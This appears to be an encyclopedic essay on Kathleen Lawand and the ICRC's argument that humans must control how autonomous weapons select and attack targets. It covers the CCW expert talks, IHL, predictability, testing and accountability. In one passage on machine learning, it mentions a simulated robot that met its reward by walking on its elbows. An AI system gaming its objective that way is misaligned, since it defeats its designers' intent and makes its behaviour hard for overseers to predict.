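# Kathleen Lawand and the ICRC's notion of human control over the use of force

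## Kathleen Lawand, the ICRC and the first talks on autonomous weapons

Kathleen Lawand is an international lawyer who headed the Arms Unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) from 2012 to 2020. In those years governments began to discuss autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Some were already in service, for instance to shoot down rockets and missiles heading for a ship or a base, and armed forces were interested in giving machines more independence. Lawand became one of the ICRC's main public voices on the subject. She and her colleagues argued that people must keep control over the use of force, and above all over a weapon's "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Governments soon agreed with the general idea, but they have found it much harder to agree on what such control consists of and whether new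 law should spell it out.

### The ICRC and the law of war

The ICRC was founded in 1863 and is based in Geneva. It protects and assists victims of armed conflict, and its work led to the Geneva Conventions. The current conventions date from 1949 and form the core of the law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law (IHL). *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) describes IHL as the rules that apply during armed conflict to protect people who do not fight, or no longer fight, and to regulate how others fight.

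Three of those rules come up regularly in debates on autonomous weapons. Under the rule of distinction, the parties to a conflict may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians who take no part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires whoever plans or carries out an attack to check what the target is, choose means that spare civilians as far as possible, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

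The ICRC cannot enact or enforce these rules, since only states can make treaties. Its authority comes from its mission to promote and strengthen the law, and from its long practice of bringing governments and specialists together before negotiations start. Expert meetings it convened in the 1970s formed the basis of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), according to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*. The CCW is a UN treaty whose separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. A 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, and Stop Killer Robots cited it in 2013 as an example of states banning a weapon pre-emptively.

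Neutrality shapes how the ICRC addresses governments. Its delegates work on both sides of a front line and need the trust of whoever controls the territory, so the organisation usually offers legal advice and leaves campaigning to others. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and demanded a pre-emptive ban, according to *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The ICRC sent a representative to the campaign's first conference, but only as an observer, and was still considering its own position, according to the campaign's *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*.

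The ICRC has not always kept to the role of adviser, however. In 1995 it ran a public campaign against landmines, something it had never done before. The ICRC (2026) now explicitly asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. It was more reserved in the years when Lawand spoke for it on the subject.

### Lawand and the review of new weapons

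Lawand came to the subject as a specialist in the law of weapons. She is a member of the Québec Bar with a master's degree in public international law from the London School of Economics, and she joined the ICRC in 2000 after working on disarmament, international criminal law and refugee law, according to the ICRC's *Kathleen Lawand*. She was then posted to India, West Africa and Afghanistan, and she also led the lawyers who advise the ICRC's field operations. As head of the Arms Unit, she led the ICRC's delegations to the negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and to the formal Group of Governmental Experts that took over the CCW's discussion of autonomous weapons after the early, informal meetings. The dates of her time as head of the unit come from *Ms Kathleen Lawand*, a profile by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), where she is a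 fellow.

Her best-documented legal writing from before that time is the 2006 guide. Its title page names Lawand as principal author and credits Robin Coupland and Peter Herby, also of the Arms Unit, with contributions. Government experts from ten countries commented on the drafts. The guide covers weapon reviews, a duty under article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty gives no method for this, and few states had worked one out. Lawand and her colleagues could list only six that had shown the ICRC the instruments setting up their reviews: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom reported that they carried out reviews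 but had not released their instructions.

The guide advises that reviewers cannot judge a weapon without considering how its users are expected to employ it. They should also examine data on its actual technical performance and consider the Martens clause, an old provision of the law of war under which the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" still offer protection where no treaty covers the case. The ICRC's later argument for human control draws on all three recommendations.

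Two colleagues in the Arms Unit worked on autonomous weapons with Lawand for much of this period. Neil Davison was the unit's science adviser and, by 2016, its scientific and policy adviser. Gilles Giacca was a legal adviser there by 2016. Nathalie Weizmann was a legal adviser at the time of the ICRC's first expert meeting in 2014.

### From the first warning to the six questions

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, in a report on the challenges of contemporary armed conflict for the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which states also attend. It asked governments to consider the legal, ethical and societal issues before they developed or deployed such weapons. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, recommended national moratoria on such weapons. In November France, as chair of that year's CCW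 meeting, proposed a mandate to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

Before those talks opened, the ICRC held its own meeting in Geneva from 26 to 28 March 2014, with government experts from 21 states and 13 independent experts. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council took part, as did Israel, India, Pakistan and South Korea. The independent experts included Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who presented research on building ethical restraints into lethal machines; Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics who spoke on human supervisory control; and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Lawand chaired two sessions, one on existing and new weapons and one on public conscience and human oversight.

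The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the full report of the meeting, records much disagreement. Participants recognised that human control over selecting and attacking targets was important, but were less clear about what would make it "meaningful", a term the British organisation Article 36 had introduced to the debate. Nobody doubted that IHL governs autonomous weapons, but some thought the existing law sufficient, while others wanted an explicit ban or a new legal norm that would require meaningful human control and define it.

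The CCW's first Meeting of Experts opened in Geneva on 13 May 2014. A news release by the ICRC the day before had announced that Lawand would present the highlights of the March meeting at the opening session and set out the questions that states should address. There were six of them in the address, published as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014):

1. What should the discussions cover? The ICRC had chosen a broad scope for its own meeting: any weapon that can independently select and attack targets. It left out weapons whose critical functions a human operator controls remotely, but stressed that present technology, too, may raise legal and ethical concerns.
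2. What is "meaningful human control"? Is the required level the same in all circumstances, and how would states put the idea into practice?
3. What lessons can states draw from autonomy in existing weapons? The ICRC suggested that they share their weapon reviews of systems already in use.
4. What does increasing autonomy imply for compliance with IHL? A more autonomous weapon may be less predictable, which makes it hard to test and hard to guarantee as lawful.
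5. Are autonomous weapons necessary? If armed forces can accomplish the same tasks under direct human control, for instance by remote operation, they may not need autonomy in the critical functions, at least in most circumstances.
6. Are such weapons ethically and morally acceptable, given the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience?

Most of these are open questions, as one would expect from an adviser who had just heard 21 governments disagree. The fifth and sixth come closer to taking a position. In the fifth, the ICRC invites states to show that they need autonomy at all, rather than asking critics to show that it does harm. The ICRC called the sixth "perhaps the fundamental question" and spoke of "deep discomfort" at any weapon that places the use of force beyond human control, but it did not claim that this discomfort settled the law.

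### The second round, 2015 and 2016

The CCW held further expert meetings in April 2015 and April 2016. The headings of the ICRC's statements to these meetings suggest how its tone changed. The heading of *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015) was the question "Is it morally acceptable for a machine to make life and death decisions?", while that of *Autonomous weapons* (2016) was the assertion "Decisions to kill and destroy are a human responsibility".

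Between the two, on 15 and 16 March 2016, the ICRC held its second expert meeting in Versoix, near Geneva, with 20 states and 14 individual experts. It was narrower than the first and followed up the third of the six questions. Speakers reviewed existing weapons by type: missile and rocket defences, systems that protect armoured vehicles, sentry guns, loitering munitions, torpedoes and sea mines. For each type, the organisers asked what targets armed forces use it against, where, for how long, and under what supervision. The aim was to learn from weapons already in service where the limits on autonomy should lie.

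Lawand chaired the session on the legal and ethical implications of autonomy and the closing session on possible responses, whose agenda included the question of whether states needed specific requirements for human control. Giacca chaired the session on human control, where Richard Moyes of Article 36 spoke. By this time government experts broadly agreed that humans must retain control, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), but still differed over whether to call it "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective", and had not settled its type or degree.

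In April 2016, a week after the third CCW meeting, Lawand gave the keynote address in London at the annual meeting of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In the speech, described in the ICRC article *Autonomous weapons systems*, she called the campaign very effective in raising awareness but declined to join its call for a ban. She asked states to be more open about their new weapons technologies, and said that information on existing systems was "critical" to learning from their use. Ten years after the guide, the weapon review was still a large part of her case. She described it as an "under-implemented" duty and saw the unprecedented attention states were now paying to it as a benefit of the CCW talks that had little to do with a ban.

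### Whose words are whose

According to GCSP's description of her post, Lawand oversaw the development of the ICRC's legal and policy positions on weapons, so the papers of those years came out of work she directed. They present the ICRC's positions, however, and she did not necessarily write any particular sentence in them. Even the published address of 13 May 2014 does not name a speaker, and its attribution to Lawand is based on the news release of the day before.

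Lawand's statements in her own name survive mainly as quotations in ICRC releases and in the article on the London speech. These, too, are largely official language. In the May 2014 release, she identifies the "central issue" as the potential absence of human control over the critical functions. The same phrase occurs in the address itself and again in London two years later. The quotations are good evidence of what the ICRC wanted governments to hear, but they provide little insight into any private view Lawand may have held.

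The reports of the two expert meetings are easier to misread because each combines texts of different standing. The ICRC wrote the summaries and takes sole responsibility for them, but they mostly report what other people said. Both meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without revealing who said it, so opinions appear under labels such as "one speaker" or "some participants". Individual experts are responsible for the presentations printed after the summary. The third part of each report is a background paper by the ICRC. In 2014 the ICRC warned that this paper did not necessarily represent its institutional positions. The introduction to the 2016 report contains no such warning, so the later paper carries somewhat more weight.

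In the 2014 summary, "some" participants hold that respect for human dignity rules out handing the capacity to kill to a machine. Quoting this as ICRC policy would be a mistake, because in May 2014 the ICRC was still asking states whether such weapons were morally acceptable. In *Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC news release issued after the formal expert group had begun its work, Lawand answered the question in her own name: "Decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans."

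## Why humans must control the selection and attack of targets

Lawand said that decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans. These decisions concern a small part of what a weapon does, the selection and attack of targets, which the ICRC calls its critical functions. The ICRC has argued on legal, ethical and military grounds that people should control these functions. It does not call a weapon autonomous just because the weapon steers or lands itself.

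### The critical functions

For its first expert meeting, the ICRC (2014) listed four critical functions: "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets". *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for the third CCW meeting, reduced them to two. To select is to "search for or detect, identify, track, select" a target, and to attack is to "use force against, neutralize, damage or destroy" it. Much of the change is reorganization, since acquiring and tracking became steps within selection, but the newer wording makes it clearer that force short of destruction counts as an attack.

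The definition of an autonomous weapon includes the phrase "without human intervention", even though a person always switches the weapon on. According to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the weapon then applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular vehicle, and probably will not know in advance which one the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

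Several weapons already in service fit this description. Davison and Giacca listed many of them in their background paper for the ICRC's 2016 meeting, though they noted that the paper did not necessarily represent the ICRC's positions. Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun, detect an incoming projectile by radar, estimate its path and shoot it down without a further order. At least 30 states own weapons of this type, some of which date from the 1980s. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, something between a missile and an unmanned aircraft, which searches an area for enemy radars and attacks those that match its stored signatures.

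Remotely controlled drones fall outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. The sentry guns in use in 2016 also fell outside it, as far as the ICRC knew, because they could find a human target by themselves but left the decision to shoot to a remote operator. The ICRC does regard landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because nobody decides which particular person or vehicle sets one off.

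Some governments and experts would exclude such simple devices by distinguishing "automated" weapons from "autonomous" ones. British officials told the 2014 meeting that an automated system follows pre-defined rules with predictable outcomes, whereas an autonomous one understands "higher level intent and direction". No weapon could yet do that, so British policy on autonomous weapons covered only future systems. The ICRC ignored the distinction partly because there is no clear technical line between the two, as all three speakers in the 2016 session on definitions agreed. Both kinds of weapon also raise the same questions: whether the weapon can select and attack targets lawfully, whether anyone is accountable if it does not, and whether it is ethical to let a weapon make these attacks. The ICRC therefore based its definition on what the human does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine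 is.

Some participants in Versoix thought the definition too broad, particularly for regulation, because it covers weapons that states already consider lawful. One stressed that states would need a narrower definition before they could agree on rules. The ICRC answered that it had included existing weapons to learn from their constraints, and that it had not drawn up the definition to establish a prohibition. Missile defences, for instance, perform a single task, fire mainly at objects and operate within a limited area and time, and people can shut them down.

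This is a convincing argument about what to study, although weapons in service are an imperfect standard. One speaker reported that the Patriot missile-defence system had apparently hit friendly forces twice in 13 engagements. The objection holds against regulation only if every weapon under the definition must fall under the same rule. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC keeps the broad definition but proposes different rules for different weapons, so a state could accept the definition without giving up its missile defences.

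### The legal argument

The ICRC's legal case consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rules on targeting bind people. States and armed groups are abstract entities, as the ICRC points out, and can obey the law only through what human beings decide and do. Additional Protocol I addresses some precautions expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. The rules call for judgments about a particular situation. A civilian vehicle that the enemy has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it serves that purpose. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but loses protection for the duration of the act if the aim is to help the other side.
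3. People cannot transfer these duties to a machine. They may leave technical tasks to it, but they must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack, and they remain accountable for the answer.
4. People must therefore keep enough control over attacks to make these judgments.

The third premise is that a weapon has no legal obligations, however well it performs, so its user cannot transfer their own obligations to it.

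The conclusion is somewhat indefinite, because "enough" could mean a great deal or rather little. Armed forces already make some of these judgments well before anyone fires. One speaker told the ICRC's 2016 meeting that they assess the legality of pre-planned attacks at the planning stage, using tools such as estimates of collateral damage. The need for human judgment does not by itself rule out a delay between the judgment and the strike.

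In 2025 the ICRC treated each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Because the weapon then strikes without further human approval, the user has to assess at activation every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and period in which it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody can do this for a weapon that may strike almost anything almost anywhere. The control required depends on how much could change between activation and strike, so the ICRC wants tight limits on targets, area and duration.

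### The forecast about software

A different argument often accompanied this one in 2014. The highlights of the first expert meeting that the ICRC presented to the CCW included the view that software could not make the qualitative judgments needed for distinction, proportionality and precautions, and was unlikely to do so "in the foreseeable future". This forecast about technology reflected the robots of the time. According to the ICRC's summary, speakers described machines that did best at single, simple tasks and coped badly with the unexpected. One speaker listed pattern recognition among the things that humans do better than computers.

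Much of the reasoning behind that forecast is now out of date because AI has advanced. AI systems now work through long, complex problems and interpret images and ambiguous language in context, so it is no longer safe to assume that software cannot make qualitative judgments. A narrower question is whether a weapon could make such judgments reliably in combat, where it would have to rely on its own sensors against an enemy trying to deceive it. The ICRC argues that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

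The 2025 paper still contains a claim about capability, and its main example is surrender. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. Even states disagree about the signs: Belgium and France take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably assess the context. This is persuasive for weapons that compare sensor readings with a fixed profile, which is how the ICRC describes autonomous weapons in general, but less so for software that can interpret a whole scene. The article the ICRC cites on this point, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, dates from 2015.

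Progress in AI does not change the legal premises, because a more capable machine still has no duties under IHL. It does affect how much a commander may reasonably leave to the machine. The ICRC argues that the rule of precautions can oblige an attacker to choose a non-autonomous weapon if human intervention would spare civilians. By the same logic, the rule may come to count in favour of autonomous weapons in cases where they prove better at sparing civilians.

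### Three stages of control

In 2016, the ICRC distinguished three stages at which people can exercise control over a weapon: development, which includes programming; activation, when a commander or operator decides to use the weapon; and operation, when the weapon selects and attacks targets.

Two weapons discussed in Versoix show how much the last stage can vary. The Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM) protects military bases. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out zones in which the system may fire. A commander decides when to activate it, supervises it and can stop an attack at any time. The Mark 60 CAPTOR is a torpedo in a capsule tethered to the seabed, where it waits for a submarine that matches its stored signatures. Nobody can communicate with it after a navy puts it in place.

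Human control over a weapon like the CAPTOR depends entirely on what people do before it starts operating. In April 2016 the ICRC told the CCW that it "remains unclear" whether careful design and a well-judged decision to deploy the weapon can make up for the lack of control in operation. One speaker in Versoix had offered some support for the view that they can, arguing that with existing autonomous weapons, people dominate the targeting process as a whole because they develop the targets, choose the weapon and set its limits before activating it. The speaker also warned that weapons able to learn, or to draw up their own target lists, might take over too much of that process.

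In a statement to the CCW's expert group, the ICRC (2019) argued that humans must supervise weapons while they operate, because there is a duty to cancel an unlawful attack wherever feasible. It said the operator must have a link for calling off the attack and enough time to use it. Limits on place and duration set in advance would, it said, "generally not be sufficient" by themselves.

On this view, control at development and activation cannot usually replace control in operation. But the word "feasible" allows exceptions, and the ICRC asked states how they thought autonomy affected what is feasible. Supervision can also fail, because operators may trust a machine too much or not understand what it is doing when they need to step in. In 2025 the ICRC added a fallback requirement that weapons people cannot monitor and deactivate must be able to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup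 that ends their autonomous operation once they no longer serve their military purpose. The ICRC therefore still does not treat a lack of control in operation as unlawful in every case.

### Ethical and military grounds

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) explores the possibility that a weapon could meet every legal requirement and still be objectionable. Davison wrote the report after an August 2017 round table with independent experts, which Lawand attended as one of the ICRC's representatives. It separates objections based on the limits of technology from those that would apply to any machine, however capable. Davison considered the second kind, which progress in AI does not weaken, more interesting for policy because technology is hard to predict.

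One of these objections concerns human agency, the idea that a person's intention should lie behind a decision to use force. Someone who fires a remotely controlled weapon intends to hit a specific armoured vehicle at a specific place and time, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon intends to hit armoured vehicles of a certain description within a given area over the next few hours. The ICRC argues that this more general intention weakens moral responsibility. A soldier who sees an enemy may decide not to shoot even though the law permits it, but an autonomous weapon attacks whenever it detects a matching signature. It may then be possible to explain what caused the enemy's death, but not to give a reason that justifies it in those circumstances.

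The ICRC holds that people's reasons for activating a weapon must connect directly with the consequences of the attack. It rejects, on ethical grounds, the idea that it is enough for humans to have "developed, deployed and activated the weapon system" whatever happens afterwards. Its report does not exclude all autonomy, and it leaves open how close the connection must be.

Human dignity is a related concern, because how people die matters even if they are lawful targets. Christof Heyns, the former UN special rapporteur, said that people targeted by autonomous weapons "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The main ethical argument on the other side is that fewer civilians will die if autonomous weapons prove more precise than human-operated ones. The ICRC replies that precision depends on a weapon's design and use, and that claims of lower risk to civilians remain contentious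 without supporting evidence. That reply was reasonable in 2018, but it would be much weaker if such evidence appeared. The report does not explain how to weigh the dignity of a combatant against the life of a civilian whom a more precise weapon would have spared.

The Martens clause connects these concerns to the law, though lawyers disagree on whether it is a binding test for weapons or only an ethical guideline. Opinion polls give some indication of the "public conscience" it refers to. In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent supported them, with opposition ranging from 31 per cent in India to 69 per cent in Russia. The ICRC cautions that public opinion is not the same as public conscience, so the polls are evidence of widespread unease but hardly of a legal rule.

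In the news release of November 2018, Lawand said that "humans cannot delegate the decision to use force and violence to machines" because it is humans who apply the law and have to respect it. The ICRC added in the surrounding text that machines cannot exercise the "uniquely human judgements" that battlefields require. Lawand's reason is the legal premise about who has the duty, and it would apply however capable the machine was. The ICRC's addition is partly another claim about capability, and has become less convincing.

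The military argument for human control is that commanders want to determine what happens in their operations. The ICRC notes that they use rules of engagement to keep weapons within their plans. For this reason, a speaker in 2014 expected supervised autonomous weapons to be more useful than unsupervised ones. But armed forces also want weapons that react faster than people, work when the enemy jams communications and need fewer operators. Military interest is the least dependable of the three grounds because it supports human control only as long as control does little to slow weapons or limit their reach.

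### Software as a form of human control

All these arguments presuppose that a weapon operating by itself is, to some degree, outside human control. "Autonomous control is human control", a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, challenges that assumption. The post followed a round table in Melbourne in March 2018 and does not represent the ICRC's position. It argues that the people who write a weapon's software define the decision process it contains. An attacker deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon is therefore choosing between a human decision made "live" and one that humans specified earlier. On this view, meaningful human control consists of whatever measures, human or technical, keep the operation within the law and the commander's intent. These may include supervision by a person in some operations but not in others.

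Readers of the post found two weak points. One asked how programmers could still be in control of a machine that had learned new behaviour. The author replied that developers would have to restrict and verify in advance what it could learn, but conceded that it was unclear whether each significant new behaviour would need another weapon review. Another reader doubted that a programmer's choice of software architecture amounts to a judgment that a particular object is a military objective. This second doubt is central to the legal argument, because IHL requires a judgment about the circumstances of the attack, and the programmer works long before the attack and does not know them. The commander must still make that judgment, even if software helps carry it out.

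The author could accept this, since the post allows that IHL may demand significant human involvement in some attacks. The ICRC now says that the decision to launch an autonomous weapon "is always made by a human", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier warnings about machines making life-and-death decisions. They still disagree about cases where human involvement would make an attack no more lawful and no more accurate. In those cases, only arguments from agency, dignity and the Martens clause could justify requiring it. The author proposes that anyone persuaded by those arguments should ask for a minimum of human involvement as a separate requirement. The ICRC's 2018 report instead includes them in its idea of control, which must be of the type and degree that "preserves human agency and upholds moral responsibility". The difference would matter in a treaty, because if the text required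 only "control" without defining it, a state could argue that well-tested software was enough.

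## Predictability, reliability and the operating context

If a treaty is to require human control, it has to say what that control consists of. In its paper for the CCW's April 2016 meeting, the ICRC (2016) listed five elements that might help:

- the predictability of the weapon in the circumstances in which its users intend or expect to use it;
- its reliability in those circumstances;
- human intervention during development, deployment and use;
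- knowledge and accurate information about how the weapon works and where it will operate;
- accountability after its use.

The ICRC presented these only as "considerations that have been suggested" and avenues for future work, not as its own test. Davison and Giacca had listed the same five in their background paper for the Versoix meeting, where they also cited similar lists by Article 36 and other organisations.

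Three years later, the ICRC published a different list in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical paper that Davison prepared after a June 2018 round table with outside experts, which Lawand attended for the ICRC. Its key aspects of control are human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate; predictability and reliability; and limits on tasks, targets, surroundings, time and space. Knowledge and accountability no longer have their own entries. This makes the list more practical, because a commander can impose a time limit, whereas accountability comes only after the event.

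### Where foreseeable effects come from

The ICRC's central claim is that nobody can predict a weapon's effects from the weapon alone, because they depend on both its technical characteristics and how people use it. In 2016 it listed the relevant factors as the weapon's task, type of target, surroundings, movement, duration of operation, ability to adapt and reliability, and the scope for human supervision. It described supervision as a way to reduce risks that arise from the other factors.

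The ICRC gave the example of a fixed missile defence system that performs a single task in uncluttered surroundings. A legal assessment may conclude that its effects are predictable enough for the operator to be accountable for them. The conclusion may be very different for a mobile weapon that searches for several types of target over a wide, cluttered area or for a long time.

The ICRC treats reliability as a narrower concept than predictability, a measure of how often a system fails. It distinguishes two kinds of predictability. In the narrow sense, a weapon is predictable if its user knows the process by which it works. In the broad sense, the user must also know what will happen as a result. An anti-personnel mine that always explodes under a certain weight is very reliable, and predictable in the narrow sense, but whoever lays it does not know who will step on it or when. Similarly,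 the user of a loitering munition does not know which radar it will strike or when.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it meets, and a commander can use it briefly on a quiet road or for much longer on a busy one. The expected number of wrong attacks is the error rate multiplied by the number of civilian vehicles it meets per hour and the number of hours it is in use.

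| | Quiet road, ten minutes | Busy road, six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles per hour | 10 | 500 |
| Civilian vehicles met | about 1.7 | 3,000 |
| Expected wrong attacks | about 0.002 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one wrong attack | about 0.2 per cent | about 95 per cent |

The weapon is equally reliable in both cases, yet the expected harm is 1,800 times greater on the busy road. (The last row assumes that one error does not make another more likely.) The commander's uncertainty is also greater there. If traffic on the busy road could be anywhere between 50 and 500 vehicles an hour, the expected number of wrong attacks would be between 0.3 and 3. On the quiet road, even ten times the expected traffic would give fewer than 0.02 expected wrong attacks.

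A commander who had all these figures could predict the total on the busy road fairly well, and that total would be a good reason not to use the weapon there. Predictability allows the commander to judge whether an attack would be lawful, but does not make it lawful. Even with the figures, the commander would not know which vehicles the weapon would attack or who would be standing next to them.

The example also favors the weapon by assuming that its error rate stays constant. The ICRC points out that reliability, too, depends on the surroundings and the task. A busy road might contain vehicles unlike any in the tests, and in war an enemy would try to deceive the sensors. Researchers have made image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by putting small stickers on the stop sign.

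### Missile defences in service

At the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting, Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the C-RAM base-defence system had protected people and property in hundreds of attacks since 2005. In the discussion, a speaker added that there had been no reports of collateral damage in 11 years. But Hall warned against treating C-RAM's features as principles for other weapons. His caution also applies to the ICRC's method of learning from systems in service.

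Ajey Lele, of India's Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, put Iron Dome's success rate at 90 per cent against threats from a range of 4 km. According to the ICRC's summary, the system had misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats on some occasions. A commander cannot use the success rate to predict how often Iron Dome might attack something it should not, because the rate measures only how often it hits its intended targets.

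Patriot apparently had two friendly-fire incidents in 13 engagements. That rate of about 15 per cent looks much worse than the one in the worked example, though the sample is very small. It is also a rate per engagement, whereas the worked example divides errors by all the civilian vehicles the weapon encounters, including those it does not attack. Patriot presumably detected many friendly aircraft without attacking them, so its error rate per aircraft was probably far below 15 per cent, yet the two incidents still happened. This is awkward for the ICRC's contrast, because Patriot is a missile defence system, a type of weapon the ICRC considers relatively predictable.

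### Learning, goal-setting and swarms

In 2016, the ICRC took the view that a weapon that sets its own goals, or learns and changes how it functions, would "by its nature" be unpredictable. Engineers who write fixed rules can work out what the software will do with a given input. With machine learning, they supply data or a goal, and the software develops its own way of producing results. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot whose designers rewarded it for walking with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. The robot ended up walking on its elbows while on its back.

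In most civilian applications of machine learning in 2019, training stopped before anyone used the software, so engineers could at least test a fixed version. Software that continues to learn in use may come to differ from the version they tested. Heather Roff, then at Oxford, told the ICRC's 2016 meeting that there was interest in target-recognition software that could learn new targets when an enemy changed tactics. In a swarm, each weapon responds to the others as well as to its surroundings, so the group may behave in ways that tests of a single weapon would not reveal.

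Some experts in Versoix thought these problems were manageable. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist, said that engineers could express the uncertainty as probabilities and perhaps set bounds on the worst case. Alan Schuller of the US Naval War College argued that only functions that affect compliance with IHL need to be predictable. But it can be difficult to tell which functions those are. One speaker at the ICRC's meeting described a ground robot that had strict limits on its target but could choose any route, so it might harm civilians by driving through a village.

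Software has since become much better at recognising objects and interpreting scenes, which may reduce error rates. But the user cannot infer from a lower error rate which target the weapon will attack, or what it will have learned by then. The ICRC's 2025 position is that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, and that the user must assess every possible strike at that point. This makes learning in use particularly hard to justify, because the software might change between the user's assessment and the strike. Such a weapon would be an obvious candidate for the prohibition on unpredictable weapons that the ICRC proposes in 2026.

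### Testing and weapon reviews

States need test results to carry out a weapon review, and those results are hard to obtain even for software that no longer changes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon in the example makes fewer than 1 error in 1,000 encounters, testers would need about 3,000 error-free encounters under conditions like those of the planned operation. They would have to repeat the tests for different surroundings or a new version of the software.

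The ICRC notes that testers cannot try every possible input, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have covered. Simulations allow more tests, but they are only as good as their designers' knowledge of what might happen in reality. Self-driving cars may need millions or billions of kilometres of driving to gather enough data on rare situations, even though most people on the road, unlike an enemy in combat, are not trying to deceive the system.

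There was also no agreed way to interpret test results. A speaker told the ICRC's 2016 meeting that civilian engineers had no standards for testing autonomous systems and did not agree on how to measure performance or how much failure to tolerate. Zhang Xinli of China's Ministry of Defence asked how closely a simulated environment could match a real battlefield.

Autonomy also gives the reviewers more to examine. The commander normally decides whether a particular attack is lawful, but if the weapon itself selects the targets, the ICRC expects the review to establish with "a very high level of confidence" that it can do so lawfully. One participant in Versoix argued that whenever a weapon modified its own functioning, it would in principle become a new weapon and need a new review, but no state could carry out such a review during an attack.

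### Who answers for an unpredictable weapon

Unpredictability can make it harder to convict anyone of a war crime, because the person who programmed or launched the weapon may not have intended, or even foreseen, an attack on civilians. Paola Gaeta, a professor at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, explained at the ICRC's meeting that the required proof of intent depends on the court. The International Criminal Court would require proof that the accused intended the violation or knew with certainty that it would occur. Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to punish "wilful" attacks on civilians, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilful" to include cases where the accused accepted the risk.

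In the worked example, a commander who knew the figures and still sent the weapon to the busy road would have accepted a 95 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack. That might be enough for a national court applying the lower standard, but the International Criminal Court could object that a 95 per cent chance is not certainty.

Unpredictability can also count against the accused. The ICRC argued in 2016 that commanders who knowingly deploy a weapon whose effects they cannot predict may be criminally responsible for serious violations, if deploying it was reckless in the circumstances. The hardest person to convict would be someone who relied in good faith on test results that turned out to be wrong.

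A state's responsibility does not depend on what any individual intended or knew. According to Gaeta, an ordinary malfunction would not excuse a state whose autonomous weapon violated IHL, and the state would owe the victims full reparation. In the ICRC's view, a state would also be responsible for using a weapon it had not adequately tested or reviewed. State responsibility gives governments a reason to test thoroughly, although it does not lead to any individual being punished.

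### Practical control measures

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) turn these concerns into measures that armed forces could apply. The report came out of a joint project by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. Lawand was one of its peer reviewers, but the views are the authors' own. Experts at the project's workshop disagreed on whether better technology might one day make human control during an attack less necessary, but both sides accepted three types of measure as a minimum: control over the weapon's parameters of use, control over its environment, and control through interaction between people and the machine.

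Parameters of use include the types of target, the area and duration of operation, and mechanisms that shut the weapon down if something goes wrong. Reducing the operation on the busy road to ten minutes would lower the expected number of wrong attacks from 3 to about 0.08. Restrictions on targets work best for things that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles. A bridge may be a military objective only temporarily, and a weapon cannot determine from the bridge's shape whether it still is one.

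Control over the environment means keeping civilians away from the weapon. In the example, closing the busy road would prevent the wrong attacks if the closure held. Boulanin and colleagues point out that fences and warning signs did not do enough to protect civilians from anti-personnel mines, which states prohibited by treaty in 1997.

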